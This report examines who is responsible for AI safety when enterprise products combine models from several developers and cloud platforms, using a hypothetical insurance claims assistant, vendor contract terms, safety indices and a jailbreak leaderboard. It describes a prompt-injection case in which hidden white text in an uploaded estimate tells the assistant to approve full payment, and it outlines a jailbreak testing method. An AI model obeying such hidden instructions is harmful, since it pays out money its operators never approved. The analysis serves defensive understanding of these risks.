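# Who is responsible for AI safety when enterprise products use models from several vendors

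## The companies between a model and its user

Most businesses that use a large language model get it through other companies. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek trains the model. A cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry offers it alongside rival developers' models through a single account, a product vendor builds software on it, and an enterprise customer buys that software for its staff or its own customers. Safety in this setting covers harmful output, dangerous capabilities and failures to follow instructions. Each company in the chain can do only part of what is needed to address these problems. Developers differ in how they test, document and monitor their models, so a product that uses three developers' models depends on three separate sets of safety work.

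### A claims assistant and its suppliers

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells insurers an assistant for handling claims and runs it on Bedrock, the model catalogue of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A policyholder with a burst pipe sends a message and uploads a plumber's estimate. A cheap model from DeepSeek sorts the message by type of claim. An OpenAI model compares the estimate with the policy and calculates what the insurer owes. Anthropic's model, Claude, drafts the reply. If the amount is small, the assistant pays it without waiting for staff approval.

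In this example, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic are the developers, Amazon is the cloud platform, the software company is the product vendor, the insurer is the enterprise customer and the policyholder is the end user. One company can have more than one of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models and sells them on its own cloud. Microsoft runs Foundry and is also the vendor of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and its other office programs. An insurer that wrote its own claims assistant would be its own product vendor.

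Suppose the plumber's estimate contains an instruction to approve the full amount, written in white text on a white background, and the assistant follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI could have trained its model to ignore instructions inside documents. Amazon could have offered a filter that catches them. The vendor could have stripped invisible text from uploads, and the insurer could have required a person to approve every payment. Each company might reasonably have expected one of the others to prevent the attack.

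### How rival models came to share a catalogue

In August 2023 Google added Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 to its cloud, as Bloomberg's *Google To Add AI Models From Meta, Anthropic to Its Cloud Platform* (2023) reported. Microsoft and Amazon already sold models from several developers, according to The Decoder's *Google expands cloud AI offering with Meta, Anthropic and PaLM update*, which put Google's catalogue at more than 100 models. Among the big cloud platforms, only Microsoft had OpenAI's GPT models.

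Two years later, on 24 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it was adding Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 to Microsoft 365 Copilot alongside OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2025). Customers had to opt in, and Claude ran outside Microsoft's own environment, at first under Anthropic's terms. In January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf, and Microsoft switched Claude on by default for commercial customers outside the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026) found that some features, such as Copilot Cowork, run on Claude and offer no choice of model, and that it is not always clear which model a feature uses. The data also leaves Microsoft's cloud for Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres. A request typed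 into a Microsoft product can therefore depend on Microsoft, Anthropic and either Amazon or Google, both of which compete directly with Microsoft in cloud computing.

OpenAI's frontier models arrived on Amazon's cloud in a limited preview on 28 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026; AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026). OpenAI had loosened its ties with Microsoft the day before (Sophia, *OpenAI brings latest AI models, Codex coding agent to Amazon Bedrock*, Reuters, 2026). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed on Bedrock in June, and the GPT-5.6 family reached general availability after that. Amazon charges the same prices as OpenAI and counts the spending toward a customer's existing AWS commitments (Amazon, 2026). A company that has already committed to spending money with AWS therefore has a reason to buy OpenAI's models there rather than from OpenAI.

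Google Cloud was next to offer OpenAI's models, under a deal OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026 (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, Axios). According to *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* (Morange), Google now describes itself as the only one of the largest cloud providers with all three leading closed models (those whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves), in a catalogue of more than 200. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the initial OpenAI offering as a private preview. The preview was by invitation and ruled out use in live products, according to *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (EconoTimes, 2026). An insurer choosing a platform that month could have tried OpenAI's models on Google Cloud but could not have let them answer policyholders, which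 is why the claims assistant runs on Bedrock.

A buyer may also be unable to tell from the catalogue entry which company runs the model. Morange reports that Google Cloud now sells Claude in two forms, one that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages.

### What a safety standard consists of

A buyer who asks about a supplier's safety standards is asking about at least six kinds of work. No single certificate covers them all, and most of them could be done by more than one company.

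| Kind of work | What it means for the claims assistant | Who could perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Trying out harmful requests and hidden instructions on each model and on the finished assistant | Each developer for its own model; Amazon before it lists a model; the vendor for the three models together; the insurer on its own claims |
| Safeguards | Training models to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, requiring approval for payments | Developers train refusals; Amazon and the vendor can add filters; the vendor and the insurer decide what the assistant may do alone |
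| Misuse monitoring | Analysing prompts and outputs for signs of serious abuse | Any company that receives the prompts and has the right to read them |
| Documentation | Publishing test results, known weaknesses and intended uses | Developers for the models; the vendor for the assistant |
| Notice of changes | Warning that a model will change or disappear | Developers tell Amazon, Amazon tells the vendor, the vendor tells the insurer |
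| Response to faults | Fixing the fault, limiting the damage and telling those affected | Developers retrain; Amazon can withdraw a model; the vendor can switch models; the insurer can turn the assistant off |

The third column lists who could do the work, whether or not they have committed to doing it. Four companies could do the testing, but they may not all do it, since each may treat the others' work as a reason to do less of its own. The vendor is the first company in the chain that can test the three models together, because it is the first to have them connected. Anthropic, for example, can test how Claude treats a hostile document, but not how Claude treats an OpenAI model's summary of that document inside a product Anthropic has never seen.

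DeepSeek's model complicates the table further because it is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run them. A cloud platform can run the model on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any prompts, in which case DeepSeek cannot monitor misuse. Other companies can also retrain the model without DeepSeek's involvement.

### Shared responsibility and the missing third party

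Cloud companies have long divided work with their customers under an arrangement they call shared responsibility. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* applies it to the model catalogue. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs its services. Outside auditors regularly test that infrastructure. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. How much this includes depends on the service, the sensitivity of the customer's data, the customer's own requirements and the applicable law.

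For ordinary computing this works well enough, because each side answers for what it controls. AWS is responsible if an intruder gets into a data centre, and the software company is responsible if it leaves a folder of claims letters open to the internet. But in the case of the doctored estimate, the model followed an instruction it should have ignored, even though the servers ran correctly and the access settings were right. That tendency came from training, and the company that trained the model is not one of the two parties in the formula.

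The vendor, as Bedrock's customer, is arguably partly responsible for the model's behaviour, because it chose the model and can configure Bedrock's filters, called guardrails. An assistant with no filter and an unlimited power to pay claims would be badly configured whatever model it used. But the vendor cannot inspect or alter the training of a closed model, and a filter stops only what it can detect. The vendor also chooses the model with little of the information it needs to choose well, which would include the developers' test results in a form it can compare.

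*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a different rule, under which each company would carry responsibility according to its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This suits the claims assistant better than a division into two halves, because it gives OpenAI a share for the model and the vendor a share for letting the assistant pay claims unsupervised. But responsibility would also depend a good deal on what each company knew, and companies in these chains often know very little about one another.

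### Why knowledge of a risk gets lost

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those companies deal with, but it may know nothing about the chain beyond them. The insurer knows its software company and perhaps knows about Bedrock, but it may not know that a DeepSeek model sorts its mail. Likewise, a developer may never learn that its model is deciding insurance claims.

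Developers know how they trained and tested a model but little about how it is used, while customers know how they use it but usually cannot see the training or testing. Assessing a risk takes both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company has enough of both. They argue that risk management may even be the wrong approach to governing such systems.

That last step seems too strong. The vendor can run a thousand doctored estimates through its assistant and count the wrongful payments without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. A developer can also reach buyers it has never heard of by publishing its test results. The argument is stronger for faults that someone can find only by comparing details of the model's training with details of its use. The 2023 paper's argument is also conceptual, with no measurements of how much any real company can observe.

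*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes three reasons why a warning about a risk may never arrive. A supplier may know about the risk and keep quiet, most likely for commercial confidentiality. It may not know that it has created one. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and so appear only in use. A contract can oblige a supplier to disclose what it knows, but in the second and third cases someone has to look for the risk first.

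System prompts are a small example of the third kind. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, and several companies in a chain can each add one. As *Position is Power* (2025) points out, each company sees only its own. The vendor might tell the model to settle claims quickly while the insurer tells it to be suspicious of large estimates. Both instructions are sensible, but neither company could predict from its own prompt how the model will respond to both.

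*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents a supply chain as a directed graph, in which each node is a model or a dataset and an arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. If a company can see only *m* arrows back from its own product, it can't see how components further back interact. For example, the vendor might have Claude check the OpenAI model's arithmetic on coverage. The check is less useful if both models learned the same mistakes from the same data, and the vendor, one step away from each model, can't see whether they did.

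The graph also provides a definition of dispersed control, which exists when an upstream change alters a product in a way that no adjustment to the product can undo. For example, an update to the OpenAI model might change how it interprets policy exclusions, and the vendor might be unable to restore the old behaviour by rewriting its instructions to the model.

Hopkins and colleagues then asked what happens to information as companies pass it along. Their case is a hiring tool whose maker must explain each decision but cannot examine the upstream models. Every company supplies an approximate explanation of its own model, namely how much the output moves when each input moves slightly, and the next company multiplies that explanation into its own. Each approximation contains some error. For a straight chain of *d* models, with the hiring tool as number 1 and the furthest upstream model as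 number *d*, the expected squared errors obey

```
error(1) ≤ C^(d−1) · error(d) + K · (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2))
```

where C and K are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the approximations are. With C = 2 and four models, the bound multiplies the original error by eight and adds 7K. (If C is below one, the bound does not grow in this way.) In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the passed-on explanations drifted further from direct ones as the chains grew longer and wider. A rejected applicant who followed a passed-on explanation would also have had to change more about their application to reverse the decision.

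How much of this applies to safety information depends on how companies pass the information on. A developer's test report that reaches the insurer as an unaltered file loses nothing. The result is relevant when each company condenses what it received and adds its own estimate, as a vendor does when it reduces three developers' reports to one line in a sales questionnaire. Chains like the insurer's are also short, so the exponent stays small. The paper's second case study may matter more in practice. When a base model met a fairness requirement, models that other companies adapted from it did not reliably meet the same requirement. The experiments tested fairness, not refusals, but they give a vendor that retrains a model on claims data a reason to repeat the developer's safety tests instead of citing them.

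In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) set out to map the real network of business relationships between organisations. They searched the public web month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for news of 36 model developers, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. They found about 9,700 organisations and removed those that rarely appeared, which left 4,520 with 37,472 ties between them.

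The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the ties among companies, and about 85% of those that concern models. To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues sorted the network into clusters and counted each organisation's neighbours outside its own cluster. For models, OpenAI came first with 213, followed by Google with 177 and Anthropic with 168. A fault at one of these developers could reach many otherwise unrelated products. In the part of the map that covers supply, Amazon has 198 direct ties and Google has 426, yet they reach almost the same number of organisations within two steps, 1,018 and 1,019 respectively. Much of Amazon's reach therefore runs through intermediaries, whose customers may not know that Amazon is involved.

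The searches behind these figures started from large developers, so the map is densest around them and probably overstates how central they are. The map also counts relationships rather than sales, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Of 50 extracted relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available. A larger gap is that the map misses private business that leaves no public documents. The software company's use of a DeepSeek model would appear only if somebody had written about it publicly. Even then, the insurer would have to ask the software company what tests it had run.

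## What each way of selling a model promises

Whether the software company has to answer depends on its contract with the insurer, and how much it knows depends on its contracts with suppliers. The supplier contracts vary with the sales route, the contractual path by which a model reaches a customer. A developer can sell a model itself, a cloud platform can sell it or list it as another company's product, and a vendor can build it into software such as Copilot. Claude is a convenient example because it reaches customers in most of these ways.

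### Buying from the developer

Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service apply to customers who buy access to Claude directly, and they also appear in several of the other sales routes. For example, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces a version dated 18 August 2025.

Anthropic promises not to train models on the customer's prompts or outputs and to keep both confidential. It also promises to defend the customer if a third party sues them, claiming that Claude's output or the data Anthropic trained it on violates intellectual property rights. This promise, called an indemnity, also covers the judgment or any settlement Anthropic has approved.

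The exclusions from that indemnity matter a good deal for a product built on several models. Anthropic owes nothing to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs, or from combining Claude's output with technology or content that Anthropic did not provide. In the claims assistant, Claude's input includes the OpenAI model's output. If a publisher found its own wording in a letter to a policyholder, and that wording came from the OpenAI model, Anthropic could reasonably refuse to defend the vendor. The vendor would then have to rely on whatever OpenAI had promised, and would need logs of the traffic between the two models to show where the passage came from.

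Anthropic promises much less about what Claude will do. It provides the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or fit for a particular purpose. The customer must judge whether an output suits its use and whether a person should review it first. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, which is awkward when the output is an insurer's letter about what a policy covers. Outside the indemnities, each side's liability is capped, as far as the law allows, at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A vendor that spent $40,000 on Claude in that period could therefore recover at most $40,000 from Anthropic, even if its assistant had paid out more than that on doctored estimates.

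The contract's rules about behaviour cover only the behaviour of people. Anthropic's terms incorporate its Usage Policy by reference, so the policy binds the customer. The rules also extend to the customer's "Users", who include the customer's own clients and their end users. For the claims assistant, these are the insurer and the policyholder. If a policyholder uses the assistant for something the Usage Policy forbids, Anthropic may suspend the vendor's access without liability for the resulting losses. If a third party then sues Anthropic over the misuse, the vendor has to defend Anthropic. The vendor therefore has good reason to put the same rules in its contract with the insurer.

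### Amazon Bedrock

AWS sells some of the models on its Bedrock platform, and other companies sell the rest. Anthropic sells Claude, and AI21 Labs sells its own models. AWS sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba trains and publishes as open weights.

In its service terms, AWS classes all of these models as "Third-Party Content", and a customer accepts a model's terms by using it. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the clause from the version dated 1 October 2026 in *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*. Under its main agreement, AWS leaves customers to decide whether to use such content. The label applies to Qwen too, even though AWS is the seller and a Qwen customer on Bedrock has no sales contract with the company that trained the model. The additional terms for Qwen are links to each model's page or licence on Hugging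 Face, a site where developers publish open models.

For Claude, the additional terms are the Anthropic contract described above, including the Usage Policy, the "as is" clause and the copyright indemnity. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, AWS hosts and manages the platform, Anthropic takes no responsibility for it, and the customer must follow both companies' policies. This division is reasonably clear when a fault lies on one side, but less so when a Bedrock filter misses a hidden instruction and Claude then follows it, because each company can attribute the failure to the other.

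AWS also gives its own copyright indemnity. According to ConductAtlas's summary, it covers claims over output from "Indemnified Generative AI Services", so a customer has to check whether a service is on the list. In August 2026 AWS added three Amazon products to the list, AWS DevOps Agent, AWS Security Agent and Amazon Quick (ConductAtlas, 2026). The indemnity excludes claims over output that a customer generated from infringing inputs. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic provides the indemnity in the model's own terms.

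The software company must therefore read at least three sets of model terms for one assistant, plus AWS's own. For some of the models, there may be no company willing to defend against a copyright claim.

### Google Cloud

The archived Anthropic terms treat Google Cloud much as they treat Bedrock. Google hosts and manages the platform, which appears in the terms under its old name, Vertex AI, and collects the fees at Anthropic's rates. Anthropic states that its technology on these platforms gives it no access to customers' cloud accounts or the content in them. Because these terms describe a platform that Google manages, a customer who picks the newer version of Claude that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud should check which of them still hold.

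Google Cloud lists the services covered by its additional indemnity. For models that customers call directly, the list covers only generally available versions of five Google model families (Codey, Gemini, Imagen, PaLM and Veo). It also covers finished products such as Gemini in Workspace, Google's office suite. It includes no partner's model, so a customer who uses Claude or an OpenAI model on Google Cloud must look for copyright protection in the developer's terms.

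Preview and beta models come with even less protection. Google's list leaves out preview versions, even those of Gemini. Under the archived terms, Anthropic does not have to indemnify anyone for a beta service, and its liability for one is capped at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. A company that runs a pilot on a preview model may have almost no contractual protection during the pilot, even if it later goes live with the same model under much better terms.

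### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft divides the Foundry catalogue, which had more than 1,900 models in April 2026, into two categories. One is models "sold directly by Azure", Microsoft's cloud. These come from several developers, but Microsoft hosts and sells them under its own Product Terms. Microsoft has evaluated them, reviews them internally against its Responsible AI standards, publishes documentation on their risks and limitations, and provides support and service level agreements (commitments on matters such as availability).

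Models "from partners and community" make up the vast majority of the catalogue. Microsoft says their providers typically validate them and also manage support and maintenance. According to Microsoft, these models count as Non-Microsoft Products under the Product Terms, and the provider sets the licence terms and price through Azure's marketplace. The provider's accountability for a model and its outputs also depends on the licence.

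Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Microsoft is as answerable for the models it sells directly as it is for its own software. One passage puts these models under the Product Terms. Another exempts them from Azure's service terms and applies the licence that comes with each model. A third classes every model from a developer other than Microsoft as a Non-Microsoft Product, however Microsoft sells it. A customer who chose a directly sold model because of Microsoft's commitments would benefit from getting a list of them in writing.

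Four duties stay with the customer for every model in the catalogue:

- to comply with the law when using any model or system
- to read the model's description, its model card (the provider's summary of the model) and other relevant documentation
- to select a model that suits the use
- to put appropriate measures in place, including Microsoft's content filters, so that its use complies with Microsoft's acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for AI services

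The second and third duties assume that the documentation is good enough for the software company to choose a model. If a provider has published little about how its model handles instructions hidden in documents, the company may not be able to tell whether the model is suitable for handling claims.

Customers can also overlook the fourth duty. Microsoft applies a default filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm to language models that it hosts and offers as a ready-made service, and customers can turn the filter off. But the filter works only through Microsoft's own inference interface. Customers who use a different interface get no filtering unless they set it up separately. This appears to affect Claude, which customers call through Anthropic's interface.

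Claude is a partner model in Foundry. When it became generally available there in June 2026, Microsoft stated that Anthropic operates the model, processes the data and provides the service level agreement. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic is also the seller. The arrangement can look like a Microsoft one because customers see the charges on their Azure bill and go to Microsoft for support.

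Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions that customers can choose between, one "hosted on Azure" and one "hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates the service in both cases, but the models run on different companies' infrastructure. Some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure, while the Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Customers who choose Azure can keep processing within the United States, but there is no equivalent option for Europe.

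This affected European buyers. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said that a large Dutch bank would not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. OpenAI's models were easier to approve because Microsoft runs them itself and offers processing within the EU. InfoQ's evidence is a few social media comments, but they are consistent with the terms. The objections concerned who held the data and where, not how the two developers' models behaved.

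### Claude inside Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot shows how much the terms for one developer's models can differ from those for the rest of a product. When Microsoft added Claude in September 2025, it limited the models to Researcher, an agent that writes reports, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. If an administrator switched them on, Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing addendum applied instead of the Product Terms and data protection addendum that Microsoft used for the rest of Copilot. Microsoft's commitments on data residency, audit, service levels and copyright did not apply either. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* quotes Microsoft's warning that the data would be "processed outside all Microsoft‑managed environments and audit controls".

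Jisc, which advises British universities on technology, told them not to enable Claude in Copilot, according to guidance the University of Warwick gave its staff. Jisc had not yet fully analysed the risks in Anthropic's terms. It said Copilot could still be "safe and secure" as long as Claude stayed off. Every reason Warwick listed concerned data protection, compliance, service levels or copyright, so the judgement that Copilot was safe did not involve comparing what the models might do.

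On 8 December 2025, Microsoft announced that Anthropic would become a subprocessor, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025). From 7 January 2026, Microsoft applied its Product Terms, data protection addendum and Customer Copyright Commitment to Claude in Copilot. Under the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft takes on copyright claims against customers. Neither the new status nor the new terms required any change to the models.

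Claude stayed off by default in the EU, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the UK, and customers there who had opted in under the old terms had to opt in again. Claude was not available in government clouds. Microsoft also excluded Claude from its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA, and recorded the exclusion the same day.

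"Off by default" had a partial exception in Europe. Microsoft added a separate setting that allows Claude in Copilot's features for Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. Microsoft turned this setting on by default for organisations in the EU, EFTA or UK that joined Microsoft 365 after 25 March 2026, although the data still left the EU Data Boundary. An administrator who had checked only the main setting could have believed that Claude was off while staff were using it in Excel. On 1 May, Microsoft shut down the old option to use Claude under Anthropic's own terms.

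The European position is about to change again. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would process Claude requests from EU and EFTA customers inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year, and described the Claude setting as off by default. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn it on by default on 9 December. Claude will stay off in organisations that have explicitly disabled it, but will be enabled for everyone in those that have never changed the setting. Microsoft is also removing the option to allow Claude only in the office apps. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, UK customers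 will get the same default on the same day, though the EU Data Boundary does not cover them.

Even then, not every Claude model in Copilot will be under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft distinguishes models it hosts, models from subprocessors, and models from independent processors, whose terms vary. Claude Fable 5 is in the last group because Anthropic requires that Anthropic retain the data. The model is off by default everywhere, and an administrator who enables it accepts Anthropic's terms, much as in September 2025. Microsoft also labels Fable 5 a preview. If Anthropic treats it as a beta service, the customer may have no copyright indemnity from either company.

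### The same model by four routes

The table below follows a generally available Claude Opus model under standard terms.

| | Direct from Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts it | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic operates it, on Azure or its own infrastructure | Anthropic, as Microsoft's subprocessor |
| Whose terms apply | Anthropic's | Anthropic's for the model, AWS's for the platform | Anthropic's for the model, Microsoft's for the platform | Microsoft's |
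| Who has reviewed it | Anthropic | Anthropic; its terms mention no AWS review | Anthropic; Microsoft leaves validation of partner models mostly to providers | Anthropic; Microsoft also vets Anthropic's security and privacy |
| Who supports it | Anthropic | AWS for the platform | Microsoft handles requests; Anthropic gives the service level agreement | Microsoft |
| Who covers copyright claims | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft |
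| Warranty that outputs are accurate or fit for purpose | None | None from Anthropic | None from Anthropic | None in Microsoft's published requirements for subprocessors |

The first three columns describe nearly the same contract. A company that moves from Anthropic to Bedrock or Foundry changes who bills it and where the model runs, but keeps Anthropic's disclaimers and indemnity.

Copilot is different because the customer's contract is with Microsoft instead of Anthropic. This helps particularly with copyright. Microsoft says Researcher can draft a report with one model and improve it with another. If a passage infringes someone's copyright, the customer can go to Microsoft without first working out which model wrote it. The software company that connected its three models itself has no single supplier to go to.

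### Data, copyright and behaviour

Most of these promises concern data or copyright: who may see a prompt, where the companies process it, whether they may train on it, and who will defend a copyright claim. These are real protections, and Microsoft's January 2026 change gave Copilot customers considerably more of them. But the companies could keep all of these promises and the model could still obey the white text in the plumber's estimate.

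Before Microsoft accepts a subprocessor, it checks the company's security, compliance and privacy controls, and it continues to monitor them. The subprocessor may use customer data only to provide the service. Microsoft's published description of this process includes no requirement about what a model must refuse or how reliably it must follow instructions.

Microsoft says it evaluates the models it sells directly and reviews them against its Responsible AI standards, which is the closest thing to a promise about behaviour. It offers less for partner models, so buyers have a reason to prefer the ones Microsoft sells directly, other things being equal. But the review does not guarantee any particular result, such as a limit on how often a model will follow hidden instructions, and its value depends on what Microsoft tests.

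Developers have a fair reason not to guarantee outputs. Anthropic does not choose the claims assistant's instructions or decide that it may pay claims without approval, and no developer can promise that its model will never be fooled. That reason does not apply to work a developer fully controls, such as running a named safety test on each new version and giving customers the results. Anthropic's standard commercial terms do not commit it to such work either, so a customer who wants that commitment has to negotiate for it.

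## How developers differ and what platforms test before selling

The standard contracts let each developer decide what safety testing to do, so a vendor choosing models has to rely on what each one tests and publishes. The vendor of the claims assistant has to compare the practices of DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, which differ widely, and find out whether Amazon checked any of their models itself.

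### What developers test and publish

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts graded the developers from A to F in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

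Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, which appears as a C in the report's table and as a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai each got a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

The overall grade is less useful to a business buyer because it also reflects military contracts, whistleblower policies and plans for controlling superhuman AI. The Risk Assessment domain is more useful because it covers much of what developers put in their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in this domain. All three companies test versions of their models that comply with every request, which shows what a model can do before safeguards limit it. They also bring in outside testers and pay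 people who report flaws. Two reviewers considered OpenAI's testing the broadest, and one praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can carry out AI research by itself or scheme against its operators. Google's model cards gave less detail. xAI published no data on AI research ability, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral gave reviewers little or nothing to assess.

The leading developers also have gaps in their testing. None of the nine ran controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps a person cause harm. Almost none had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. A system card is therefore mostly a developer's account of its own work. The institute could not verify companies' claims either, and had to assume that their official reports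 were true.

Five of the nine developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. The frameworks rarely give measurable thresholds. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

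The promises in these documents also change. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. For example, Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, and now promises only to consider it, depending on its competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. One argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. But a vendor that cited the old pledge in a sales questionnaire now has a wrong answer on file, and would not have been notified under the standard contract.

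A second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company built its model, the model itself and what happens after release. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall comes from stricter indicators. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish their models' weights, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). xAI tied for last with 14 and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, discloses nothing about its models' risks or how it reduces them.

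Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest. Their lead was largest on training data, computing power and other inputs, where they averaged about five times as many points as the other developers. A high score on inputs is useful to a customer worried about copyright, but much less useful to one worried about wrongful payments, like the insurer.

Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. They also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so a buyer can't tell whether a model did well only because it had seen the questions before.

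The index also partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting. Those that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, and the research team had to compile the reports for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models it scored are now old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 among them.

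A third signal is whether a developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta argued the Code restricts innovation.

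| Developer | Published safety framework | EU Code of Practice | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Risk Assessment grade, same index | Transparency score, Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | C+ | C+ | Middle group (average 36) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | C | C+ | Middle group |
| Google | Yes | Signed | C | C+ | Middle group |
| Meta | Yes | Not signed | D+ | D+ | Middle group |
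| Alibaba | No | Not signed | D- | F | 26 |
| xAI | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | F | D- | 14 |
| DeepSeek | No | Not signed | F | F | 32 |
| Mistral | No | Signed | F | F | Bottom group (average 15) |

Mistral signed the whole Code but had no published framework and came last in the safety index. A signature is evidence that a developer has accepted a way of demonstrating compliance, but it is poor evidence of how good the developer's testing is. DeepSeek's transparency score is close to the average for a group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, but its safety grades are far below theirs. A vendor that used only one of these columns could reach quite different conclusions about the model that sorts the insurer's mail, depending on which column it chose.

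### The same attacks on four models

Grading documents is a poor substitute for testing the models. Developers' test results are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests and usually measures a new model against its predecessor. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments.

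FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, attempted such a comparison in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from known methods, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced specialist. They then wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber.

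Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per area. They tried those that worked on at least half of the eight on a second set of 24, and those that passed that round on all 72. If an attack succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in an area, they counted it as a universal jailbreak, which an attacker could reuse for almost anything in that area.

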